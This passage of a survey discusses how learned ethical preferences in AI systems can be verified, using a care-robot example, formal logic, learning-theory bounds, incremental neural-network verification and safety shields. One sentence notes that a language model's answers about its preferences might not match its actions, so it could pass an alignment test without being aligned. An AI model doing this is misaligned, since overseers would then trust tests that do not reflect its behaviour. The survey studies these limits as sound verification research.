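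Dasdan and colleagues also summarise three studies that changed models' activations. Yu and colleagues found patterns of activation, called directions, that correspond to moral concerns such as care and fairness in several model families. Pushing the activations along these directions changed the models' outputs. Liga and Yu did similar work on the moral stance of Llama 3 8B, and Lee and colleagues used such directions to explain how six models correct their own moral answers.

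These directions are evidence that models represent moral concepts in a form that researchers can manipulate, but they are much less precise than a rule. If pushing along a "care" direction makes answers more caring, researchers still cannot tell from this how much harm would justify overriding a patient's refusal, and they could not derive either rule A or rule B from it.

Reward models, the networks that score answers so that developers can train a language model, pose a similar problem. They usually learn from people's comparisons of answers, which different reward functions can fit equally well. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a test of whether a trait affects the score. A language model edits the trait out of an answer while changing as little else as possible. If the score falls, the reward model probably favours that trait. A series of such tests could show that a model rewards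 politeness, but writing this as a rule would also require knowing how politeness trades off against honesty or safety in each situation.

### Who chooses the features?

GenEth can learn only about the features an ethicist gives it. If nobody lists the risk to the patient's family, no learned rule can include it. Choosing the features therefore determines much of the ethics before learning begins. The other methods depend on similar choices. Kasenberg and Scheutz supply the basic statements from which the program builds its formulas, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues supply the names of the values. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes the principles, and the wording of the request affects which ones it proposes.

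Which rule fits the cases also depends on the scores. If the ethicist had given the missed painkillers a harm score of 2 instead of 1, the third case would have been (2, 0, −2). Rule B would then have fitted the cases but rule A would not, even though the patient's situation and the ethicist's verdict were the same.

GenEth provides a partial safeguard. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. This is how its list of features grows. But a missing feature causes a contradiction only if the examples include two cases that differ in that feature alone. For example, if no case involves a patient whose illness could spread to the family, no contradiction will show that this feature is missing.

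Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree about the relevant features in many of the areas where machines are likely to work. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. They also argue that GenEth helps show whether people disagree about the features, the scores or their relative importance.

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) raises a related objection to learning ethics from data. What people do or approve of does not by itself establish what they ought to do, so judging whether the training examples are good requires independent ethical principles. Replacing ordinary people with professional ethicists does not solve this, because studies have found that ethicists' judgements are also vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors.

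Kim and colleagues propose that people write the principles in logic and use machine learning only to supply the facts needed to apply them. The care robot might learn to predict when a missed dose is dangerous, but its designers would have to decide how much danger justifies telling the doctor.

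## What can be verified about learned ethical preferences

Once learned preferences are in symbolic form, verifying them could mean checking whether they are coherent, whether they respect principles that people have fixed in advance, whether they match the preferences of the people they came from, or whether they are right.

The two rules for the care robot show how much the answers can differ. Under rule A, the robot notifies the doctor if doing so prevents harm of at least 2. Under rule B, it notifies the doctor if doing so prevents harm of at least 1 and the autonomy score is at least −1.

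| Question | Standard | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the preferences coherent? | transitivity | passes | fails |
| Do they respect fixed principles? | never lower autonomy by 2 or more unless this prevents harm of at least 3 | fails | passes |
| Do they match their source? | the ethicist's three verdicts | passes | passes |
| Are they right? | none that everyone accepts | open | open |

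### Checking the two rules

Suppose a hospital has laid down the principle in the table. A solver can search for a case in which the robot notifies the doctor and violates the principle. For rule A, the case must satisfy these constraints:

harm ≥ 2, autonomy ≤ −2, harm < 3

The solver returns (2, 0, −2), the values for harm prevented, benefit and autonomy. They describe the case of the patient who refuses the heart tablets and asks the robot not to tell the doctor. For rule B, a violation would require an autonomy value of at least −1 and at most −2, which no number satisfies, so rule B respects the principle in every possible case.

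Transitivity means that if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. Suppose the robot can also tell a nurse, and its designers apply the rules to any two of its options. Telling the nurse scores (1, 0, −1) compared with saying nothing, and telling the doctor scores the same compared with telling the nurse. Under rule B, telling the nurse is therefore preferable to silence, and telling the doctor is preferable to telling the nurse. But the differences add up, so telling the doctor scores (2, 0, −2) compared with silence, and rule B does not favour it. If the robot stays silent whenever the rule does not favour speaking, its choices form a cycle.

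Rule A passes this check. Two steps that each prevent harm of at least 2 together prevent harm of at least 4, so rule A also favours the combined step.

The solver can find these faults, but people have to decide how to repair them. One repair changes rule A to "harm at least 3, or harm at least 2 and autonomy at least −1". The new rule fits the ethicist's three cases, satisfies the principle and is transitive. Under it, the robot respects the heart patient's refusal. Alternatively, the hospital could lower the 3 in its principle to 2. Rule A would then pass unchanged, and the robot would notify the doctor about the same patient.

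A transitive rule that favours (1, 0, −1) must also favour (2, 0, −2), which the principle forbids. Repairing Rule B therefore means abandoning the verdict at (1, 0, −1), the principle or transitivity.

These checks are easy because each rule consists of one or two inequalities. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can formally certify alignment over unlimited inputs. Deciding whether a system has a given alignment property is NP-hard for simple networks. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, meaning that no method can settle every case. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and the proof about rule B covers infinitely many inputs. These results suggest that developers should look for preferences in a form that makes proofs short.

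### Coherent preferences about risk

A robot rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, so coherence also matters for preferences between risks. The standard account is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Li (2025) formalised it in Lean 4, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. *From Axioms to Algorithms* presents the result as a foundation for AI alignment, among other uses.

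The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each of a finite number of outcomes. It assumes four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
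- **Independence:** if p is better than q, it remains better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

If someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome x a number, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(p, u) = Σ p(x) u(x)

The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. A verifier would have to check separately whether a particular machine satisfies the axioms, because the theorem does not show this.

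Rule A fails this stricter check. Suppose telling the nurse prevents 1 more unit of harm than silence, and telling the doctor prevents 1 more unit than telling the nurse. If two options count as equally good whenever the rule favours neither, silence is as good as telling the nurse, and telling the nurse is as good as telling the doctor. But telling the doctor is better than silence because it prevents 2 more units of harm. No utility function can represent these preferences.

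Li's continuity axiom, as printed in both the text and the Lean code, is too strong. The usual version applies only when lottery q is strictly worse than lottery p and strictly better than lottery r. Li's version also applies when q is as good as p. If p and q are both certain recovery and r is certain death, the axiom requires some gamble between recovery and death to be better than certain recovery, while independence requires every such gamble to be worse. The same conflict arises for any strict preference, so the axioms can hold together only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries.

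Checking the proof in Lean would not reveal this problem, because a theorem can have a valid proof even if almost nobody can satisfy its assumptions. The 1944 theorem is unaffected, and restoring the usual condition would remove the contradiction. The example shows that people must validate even a machine-checked account of rational preference.

The usual axioms also contain a disputable ethical commitment. A robot that treats any risk to life as worse than any lie violates the continuity axiom, which requires it to accept some small enough risk of death, perhaps one in a billion, to avoid lying. Yet many people would not call this strict priority for life incoherent.

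### Principles about fairness

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) checked two real systems against fixed principles: COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a system that predicts whether loans will be approved.

In deontic logic, a logic of obligation, Oφ means that φ ought to be true, so φ is forbidden if O¬φ holds and permitted otherwise. Priya T.V. and Rao add operators for time, such as □ for "always". If g means that a system bases a decision on gender, □O¬g means that basing a decision on gender is always forbidden.

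Oφ ("it ought to be that φ") can be true while φ is false, since neither people nor machines always do what they ought. Proving that a loan system ought to ignore gender therefore doesn't show that it does. Priya T.V. and Rao used an automated theorem prover to compare the required properties with facts drawn from real data and predictions. Both systems they checked violated some key properties of fairness and non-discrimination and satisfied others.

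Principles against gender discrimination are easier to check than a ban on causing harm, because gender is often a column in the data. But the result depends on how the principle is worded. A loan model that never reads the gender column may still treat women worse if it uses first names or job titles that reveal gender. This model would satisfy a ban on explicit use of gender, but it might violate a limit on the difference between men's and women's approval rates. Choosing between these requirements is an ethical decision.

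### Small changes to a dilemma

When preferences exist only as a neural network, verifiers can check whether the network's answers are robust to small changes in the input. In *Exploring Verification Frameworks for Social Choice Alignment*, Ciupa, Belle and Komendantskaya (2025) propose this check for classifiers that group people's moral preferences. Their initial results indicate that small changes can affect these models in morally critical situations. They suggest alternating between verification and training to make the models more robust. They describe their position paper as an inquiry into whether verifying moral preferences is viable.

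A robustness requirement for moral judgments must specify which changes should not affect the verdict. For example, the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare, varies features such as the pedestrians' ages and whether they are crossing legally. Changing a pedestrian's age from 40 to 41 should probably not change the verdict. Changing the traffic light from green to red also alters only one feature, but many people think it should matter. Moral features, unlike pixel brightness, have no obvious scale on which small changes are unimportant.

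A robust classifier can also be consistently wrong. One that always spares the passengers passes every robustness check.

### Testing a machine against a person's values

Whether a machine's preferences match those of a particular person is a separate matter. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a short set of questions that would settle this for any robot, like a driving test. In their definition, a robot with policy π is aligned with a person if it does nearly as well by the person's reward R as the best policy would:

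V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

V* is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve from state s, V^π is the expected reward from s under the robot's policy π, and ε is the amount by which V^π may fall short of V*. For exact alignment, ε is 0.

Suppose a person weights harm prevented twice as heavily as autonomy, and the robot faces only two kinds of decision. In one, notifying the doctor scores 2 for harm prevented and −1 for autonomy. The weighted total is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the person wants the robot to notify. In the other, notifying scores 1 and −3. The total is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the person wants it to respect the refusal. A robot that gives harm prevented the weight w₁ and autonomy the weight w₂ makes the same choices if:

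2w₁ − w₂ > 0 and 3w₂ − w₁ > 0

Each inequality divides the possible weights into two halves, and the half that satisfies it is called a half-space. A robot with weights of 5 and 4 passes both tests, although the ratio between its weights differs from the person's. A robot with weights of 4 and 1 fails the second test and would override a refusal that the person wants it to respect.

For longer tasks, each inequality compares the expected results of the best action with those of a worse one. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that satisfies all the inequalities is exactly aligned in the environment tested. The tester can read the robot's weights directly, work them out from its rewards or values, or ask the robot which of two courses of action it prefers.

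The proof assumes that the robot chooses the actions that maximise some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the robot and the person share. The first assumption links the robot's answers to its behaviour. A language model's answers about its preferences might not match its actions, so it could pass such a test without being aligned. The second assumption allows complex learned features, but a feature such as "harm" must be the same for the robot and the person.

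If the tester can only ask what the robot would do, exact verification is impossible. The robot may choose at random, so a good answer does not guarantee the same action next time.

Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. When a program with a known reward function took the person's place, the best tests were right every time, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right only 72% of the time, possibly because the preferences didn't fit the weighted sum or because people answered inconsistently.

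The ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choices with an ethicist's, does not make these assumptions, so agreement on its dilemmas does not guarantee agreement on others. A solver can still help by searching for a case where rules A and B differ, such as (2, 0, −2). The ethicist's answer would then eliminate one of the rules. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that the value of choosing questions this way depends on the assumed form of the preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

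### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Even unlimited data may not reveal what a person values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions each kind of data cannot distinguish.

Suppose people only rank three outcomes as worst, middle and best. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 fit this ranking, and so do 0, 9 and 10. A robot must choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average under either set of rewards, so the robot should gamble if the middle outcome is worth 1 but not if it is worth 9.

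If people choose the worse of two options more often when the options are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes can, in theory, reveal how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons can determine the reward almost completely, but only with unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the assumed pattern exactly.

Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy, because a robot can then use any of them. According to Skalse and colleagues, this holds for most kinds of data, though not for rankings without mistakes, as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

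The ambiguity can become dangerous in a new environment. Suppose that in one hospital, the doctor arrives in time after half of the robot's notifications. The true reward for notifying is 10 if the doctor arrives in time and 0 otherwise, which averages 5. A learned reward of −10 if the doctor arrives in time and 20 otherwise also averages 5. If not notifying is worth 0, the robot notifies under either reward, so demonstrations in this hospital cannot distinguish them. In another hospital, the doctor always arrives in time. Notifying there is worth 10 under the true reward but −10 under the learned one, so a robot using the learned reward stops notifying.

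Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as in this example. If the data depend only on the long-term value of each action, the learned reward may assign any average value to actions whose consequences have changed. A proof that the robot behaves well in the first hospital would therefore provide no evidence about those actions in the second. Collecting data in several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

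### People who change their answers

Comparing a machine with a person also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated six of the questions, with the patients and their features in a different order.

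One repeated question, a choice between two patients, split the answers 53% to 47%. The first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer to this question 86% of the time. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, they did so about 99% of the time. Across both studies, participants departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time.

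*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. One common type of model, trained on individual participants' answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

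People's inconsistency limits what a verifier could prove about learned ethical preferences. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, a machine that always gives that answer will match the person 86% of the time, and no other fixed answer does better. No machine can satisfy the requirement "always choose as this person would" for such questions. Developers could restrict the requirement to questions that people answer consistently, but those are mostly the questions where guidance is least needed.

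GenEth resolves contradictory verdicts by adding a feature or using a finer scale. Neither would help in the kidney studies, where people changed their answers about the same patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that a changed answer may result from tiredness, which a machine should ignore, or from reflection, which it perhaps should follow. Records of choices alone do not show which, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

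Averaging over many people removes some of the noise but requires choosing how to combine their preferences. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a system that learned from 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users and combined the users' preferences with a voting rule. The researchers could check one step of the method only on artificial data, because nobody knows which option the real users' combined preferences would select.

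*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 generated dilemmas to calculate the average effect of each of nine factors on a language model's choices, then compares these averages with those for people. Similar averages can hide disagreements about individual dilemmas. For example, one model might favour the young only when everyone crosses legally, and another only when everyone crosses illegally, yet age could have the same average effect on both.

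### Labels such as "manipulative"

All these checks rely on scores or labels that describe the situation. Drechsler and Plump make this dependence explicit in their program for ranking actions. They define an ethical model as a list of entries (P, π, h), where P is a property such as truthfulness, π is its priority, and h indicates whether it is a hard rule. The program compares two actions as follows:

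1. If only one of the actions violates a hard rule, select the other.
2. Otherwise, start at the highest priority and count how many properties each action violates there.
3. If the counts differ, select the action with fewer violations. If they are equal, move to the next priority.
4. If the counts are equal at every priority, report that the model cannot decide.

In one of their examples, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program selects the lie, without anyone having written an exception for lies that save lives. The ranking is also transitive whatever the labels are, because it always compares the same counts in the same order.

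Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination a hard rule, but not the protection of life. If the only non-discriminatory action endangers a life, the program therefore selects it over a discriminatory action that endangers nobody. They do not discuss this consequence, and they illustrate the rule only with a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience. A verifier could easily find the life-endangering case, and people would have to decide whether they had intended the program's choice.

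The program does not check its labels, so it ranks honest advice above misleading emotional pressure only if another component labels the pressure as manipulative. Drechsler and Plump compare their guarantee to a proof about a chip design, which does not cover errors in the model of the chip.

Even a good labelling component could often let manipulative messages through. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of manipulative messages, and a planner proposes ten manipulative messages and an honest one. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one manipulative message is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The ranking program will treat any missed message as acceptable, and a planner that favours persuasive messages may well choose it.

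The wording of a situation can also mislead a classifier. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a dataset of moral situations. The tests used contrast sets, which are versions of test examples altered to reveal problems with translating dilemmas into text. The classifiers were substantially less accurate on the altered versions, so high accuracy on the original examples was weak evidence that they would label a differently worded case correctly.

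Some labels are much easier to establish. Drechsler and Plump give the example that an agent may take a dangerous action only after a human has authorised it:

always (dangerous_action → authorized)

The system can set "authorized" to true only when it receives valid approval from a person, so engineers can verify this label like any other part of a program. They can also verify "dangerous action" if it means an item on a fixed list, such as deleting files or transferring money. Using "harmful action" instead would bring back the grounding problem, because whether an action is harmful depends on facts outside the system.

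### Is a declared ethics enough?

Drechsler and Plump argue that formal verification can show what a declared ethical model implies, expose its conflicts and identify cases it cannot decide. They do not claim to prove that the model is correct. Two institutions with different values could use the same program with different priorities, and anyone could inspect the difference. On this view, verification makes moral disagreement easier to discuss but cannot settle it.

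Critics of current alignment methods want more than consistency with a declared or measured set of values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to inferring values from Moral Machine answers, because people's approval of a choice does not make it right. The paper adds that designers who leave out race and ethnicity are making an ethical choice themselves, and that the resulting values neither describe the culture accurately nor have an ethical grounding.

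Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov extend the criticism to cases where reasonable people disagree. According to MINT Research's summary, *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), they examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles. They concluded that none of these methods gives enough reason to believe a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it on people who disagree.

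The two sides disagree more about what is needed before a machine acts on its preferences than about what a proof can do. If a hospital has legitimately decided when its robot may override a refusal, staff and patients need to know that the robot follows that decision, and a proof relative to the declared rule provides much of that assurance. The proof doesn't address a patient's objection to the decision itself. Whether preventing harm of 2 is enough to justify breaking a confidence, or the harm must be 3, is a question for the hospital, its patients and the law.

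## Verifying the learning procedure and systems that keep learning

If the care robot adjusts its rule whenever a patient complains, engineers need a new proof each time, unless they can prove something about the learning procedure that holds for every rule it might produce.

### A guarantee for whatever the learner returns

Statistical learning theory provides proofs of this kind. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules and returns one that gives the right answer in all m labelled cases. Engineers choose the highest error rate they will accept, ε, and the highest probability they will accept of getting a worse rule, δ. They then need this many cases:

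m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers call the returned rule "probably approximately correct" because, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on future cases is at most ε.

The proof starts with a single rule whose error rate is above ε. This rule is right in a randomly chosen case with probability below 1 − ε, so it is right in all m cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m cases is below |H| × exp(−εm). The bound on m keeps this probability at or below δ.

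Suppose the care robot's rule consists of four thresholds, for harm, benefit, autonomy and urgency, each with 32 possible values. That gives 32⁴ = 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. For an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the learner needs (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,850 labelled cases. Engineers can calculate this number before collecting any data, and the guarantee holds whichever rule the learner returns. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 70 cases, but lowering the error rate to 0.1% requires ten times as many.

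The formula requires far more cases for neural networks. The thermostat's 81 numbers, stored in 32 bits each, allow 2²⁵⁹² different networks, which requires about 180,000 cases. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights requires about a trillion. Learners often do well with much less data, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they will. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) object in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that such bounds mostly apply to somewhat unrealistic settings and require prohibitively large samples even there.

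### Rare errors and changing wards

The bound assumes that one of the candidate rules is right in every case. If people label the same case differently on different days, as they did in the kidney studies, there may be no rule that fits all the labels. The learner can then only pick the candidate with the fewest errors. To be 99% confident that every candidate's error rate in the sample is within one percentage point of its true rate, engineers would need about 96,000 cases instead of 1,850.

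The guarantee also requires future cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not cover a robot that learned on a ward for elderly patients and now works on a children's ward.

Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the overall error rate. Suppose five decisions in a thousand involve a threat to someone's life. A rule that is wrong in all five and right in the other 995 has an error rate of 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit. Engineers could require a separate guarantee for emergencies, but they would need about 1,850 labelled emergencies. At five per thousand, collecting that many would take about 370,000 cases.

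### Moral learning and the human standard

Rossi has asked whether machines can learn morality from data in a way that lets us prove nothing morally wrong will happen. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks*, reply that nobody can prove this in general, because an action is right or wrong only relative to some ethical theory. They also argue against demanding such a proof, since people sometimes act wrongly and a machine should only have to do as well as people do.

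Their model treats moral learning as approximating a function f: C → A, where C is the set of possible situations and A is the set of available actions. In an epidemic, a situation might be described by a disease's death rate and contagiousness, and the actions might be giving an unsafe vaccine or isolating patients. The machine receives examples of the best action in various situations. It learns one function per action, which estimates how good that action would be, and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

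Shaw and colleagues use the bound above to calculate how many examples would keep the error small. They also stress that the set of candidates must suit the problem, because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that a learner that does better than average on some target functions must do worse than average on others. In one illustration, two learners classify every training example correctly, but the one whose assumptions match the true function makes fewer mistakes on other examples.

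They raise a serious objection themselves. Finding a suitable set of candidates and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand, which learning was supposed to avoid.

Their result is also weaker because they draw examples uniformly from all possible situations, while a hospital encounters some situations more often than others. A rule that is wrong in 1% of possible situations could be wrong in half of actual cases if those situations are common. Rare grave errors are also unacceptable by the human standard, since a hospital would not keep a nurse who made good decisions 99% of the time but ignored every cardiac arrest.

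Because a single machine may fail these conditions, Shaw and colleagues propose that many machines learn from one another. Each machine moves its moral function towards a weighted average of the others', and a known theorem guarantees convergence if they communicate often enough. With equal weights, three robots whose harm thresholds are 1, 2 and 6 would settle on 3. If they started at 10, 20 and 60, they would settle on 30, and the proof would be just as valid, because it shows only that the machines will agree, not that the threshold they agree on is right.

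The weights depend on trust, and a machine trusts others more when they act in line with its own principles. This lets communities with different values keep them. But the network can also include humans, so robots that shared a mistaken principle could reduce a dissenting nurse's influence to zero.

Shaw and colleagues also suggest attaching a logical sentence to each unit of a neural network and raising an alarm when the sentences contradict one another. They accept that running this check after every weight change would be infeasible in a large network. They list a working consistency checker and a test of convergence as next steps.

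### Learners that can refuse to return a rule

A learning algorithm can also include a safety test and return nothing if the result fails. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed such algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user defines the unwanted behaviour, a limit on it, and the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a solution exceeding that limit. The algorithm trains on one part of the data and tests the result on the rest. It returns the result only if the test gives enough confidence that the behaviour stays within the limit.

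For example, a hospital might require that the robot wrongly breaks a confidence in at most 5% of cases, and accept a 5% chance that the algorithm returns a rule that does worse. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives this test for m held-out cases:

observed rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2m) ≤ 0.05

If a rule wrongly breaks a confidence in 1% of 1,000 held-out cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The total is 4.9%, so the algorithm returns the rule. With 500 cases, the margin grows to 5.5 points and the algorithm returns nothing, even though the rule may be good.

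The proof covers the algorithm, so nobody has to repeat it for each new rule, even if the rule is a neural network too complex to understand. Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on predicting students' grades without gender bias and on choosing insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. In both tasks, unwanted behaviour is measurable. To use the approach in ethics more broadly, someone would first have to label, for example, which breaches of confidence were wrong.

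The guarantee also applies to each run separately. If a developer runs the algorithm twenty times with fresh data and the candidate is bad every time, the chance that at least one passes could reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. As with the earlier bound, the test data must resemble future cases. Stephen Giguere and colleagues relaxed this condition in 2022 for fairness tests, allowing the proportions of different groups to change between training and use. Their method requires either the new proportions or limits on how far they can shift.

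### Checking again after every update

Some systems keep learning after a regulator approves them. The repeated scenario checks that Dennis and Fisher suggest for learned value rankings could also alert someone if a user's preferences seem to conflict with standard ethics. Suppose a patient keeps objecting to notifications, and the robot raises its harm threshold from 2 to 4. In one standard scenario, a patient might have collapsed and be refusing help, and telling the doctor would prevent a harm of 3. The robot would now stay silent because 3 is below its new threshold, so it would fail the check.

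Dennis and Fisher suggest this for future systems. It would catch only changes that affect a scenario on the list, and someone would have to decide what counts as standard ethics. Some proofs would not need repeating, though. Drechsler and Plump's program ranks actions transitively whatever priorities it receives, so transitivity needs to be proved only once. But whether the robot tells the doctor about a collapsed patient depends on the priorities, so that needs a new check each time they change.

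The checks also have to finish before the next update. Bremner and colleagues' proofs for three tasks took about three days each, too long for a robot that changes its rules every day.

Neural network verifiers normally start from scratch after every update, even a tiny one. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a program called IVAN that reuses the structure of the previous proof. A verifier that splits a problem into cases usually tries many cases that are too broad and have to be split again. IVAN keeps the splits that worked, skips the failed attempts, and drops splits that helped little. It still calculates new bounds from the new weights for every remaining case, so the new proof does not rely on the old network's behaviour.

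In the researchers' small example, a verifier that starts from scratch calculates bounds nine times, while IVAN does so three times. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The largest speedup was 43-fold. With the average speedup for image classifiers, a ten-hour proof would take about four hours. That would help with monthly updates, but it would still be too slow for a robot that learns from every conversation.

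*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that how much reuse helps depends partly on the size of the change. For a related technique that shares parts of proofs, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.91 times on some networks and slowdowns of 1% to 14% on others. The paper's program, FastCert, detects when sharing will not help and switches it off.

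In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse facts learned from one question about a network to answer later questions about the same network. When their verifier finds that a particular combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the combination and skips it in later, stricter questions. This made the verifier 1.35 times as fast at finding the largest safe change to an image, and 1.92 times as fast on a set of spacecraft docking problems, which it solved by dividing up the range of inputs.

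Such recorded facts may become false when the weights change. In the earlier two-input network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are never both on, and their sum never exceeds 1. If an update changes the second unit to h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.1), both units are on when x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.05, and the sum reaches 1.1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. A verifier that reused either fact after this update would be relying on a false claim.

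### Learning within a verified range

Engineers can avoid repeated proofs by verifying a range of parameters in advance and letting the system learn only within that range. Suppose the care robot notifies the doctor when the harm prevented is at least t, and learns t from feedback. The hospital requires the robot to notify the doctor whenever that harm is 3 or more and never when it is 1 or less. Both requirements hold for every t from 1.1 to 3. If complaints raise t to 3.4, the program resets it to 3. The original proof remains valid however long the robot keeps adapting to its patients.

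A network has many interacting parameters, so the range is much harder to find. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes replacing each weight with an interval and verifying the resulting network. The result stays valid while the weights remain inside their intervals. Wider intervals leave more room for learning but give looser bounds, which may not be enough to prove the requirement.

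In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest box of weights in which every network meets a requirement. After each training step, their program moves any weight that has left the box back to its edge. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. They note that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned updates to medical software if the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe.

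However, their experiments guarantee only average accuracy on the original task, so a rare but serious error could still occur. Their interval bounds also grow looser with each layer, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In their experiments with language models, they trained only a single linear layer on top of fixed models, for tasks such as recognising hate speech.

A verified box may leave little room to learn anything new. In one test, a network that had learned one pair of handwritten digits had to learn another pair without losing the first. Its average accuracy on the new digits was 20% when confined to the basic box, and 73% when the researchers used some examples of the new digits to choose which weights to leave free. A robot's designers would rarely have such examples in advance of what it will later need to learn.

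*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers supply a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. The program lists every state that has an unsafe action, then finds a box of weights within which the policy always chooses a safe action in those states. The guarantee covers each listed state instead of promising a good average.

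To check a state with M safe actions, the program adds up their probabilities under the policy. The state passes if the total is greater than M/(1 + M). For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe action, the total must exceed 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/4. The most probable action is therefore safe, and the robot always takes that action.

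The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. The agent learned one map and then retrained on another with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Retraining method | Safe choices in states with an unsafe action, old map | Attempts with no unsafe move, old map | Success on new map |
|---|---|---|---|
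| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Weights kept within the verified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy that is safe in 88% of dangerous states can still fail on nearly every attempt, because the agent may have to pass through one of the other 12%. Only the verified box was certain to prevent this.

The proof covers only the old map, so it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the holes in the new one. The method also requires a finite list of states and a safe initial policy. If an engineer forgets to label a hole, every policy in the box may lead the agent into it.

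### A rule layer that checks each action

Engineers do not need to verify the learner if a separate program checks every action before the machine carries it out. In reinforcement learning, researchers call such a program a shield. It replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, regardless of what the learner has learned or how often it changes. Engineers verify the shield once, as they would any other program. The cut-off on the thermostat is a simple example.

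A shield often has to check several steps ahead. Suppose a hospital robot is moving at one square per step, with two free squares between it and a bed, and can change its speed by at most one at each step. If it speeds up to two squares per step, it crosses both free squares without touching the bed, but it can then slow down only to one, so it hits the bed on the next step. A check of the next position alone would allow the robot to speed up. A shield blocks this move because every continuation ends in a collision.

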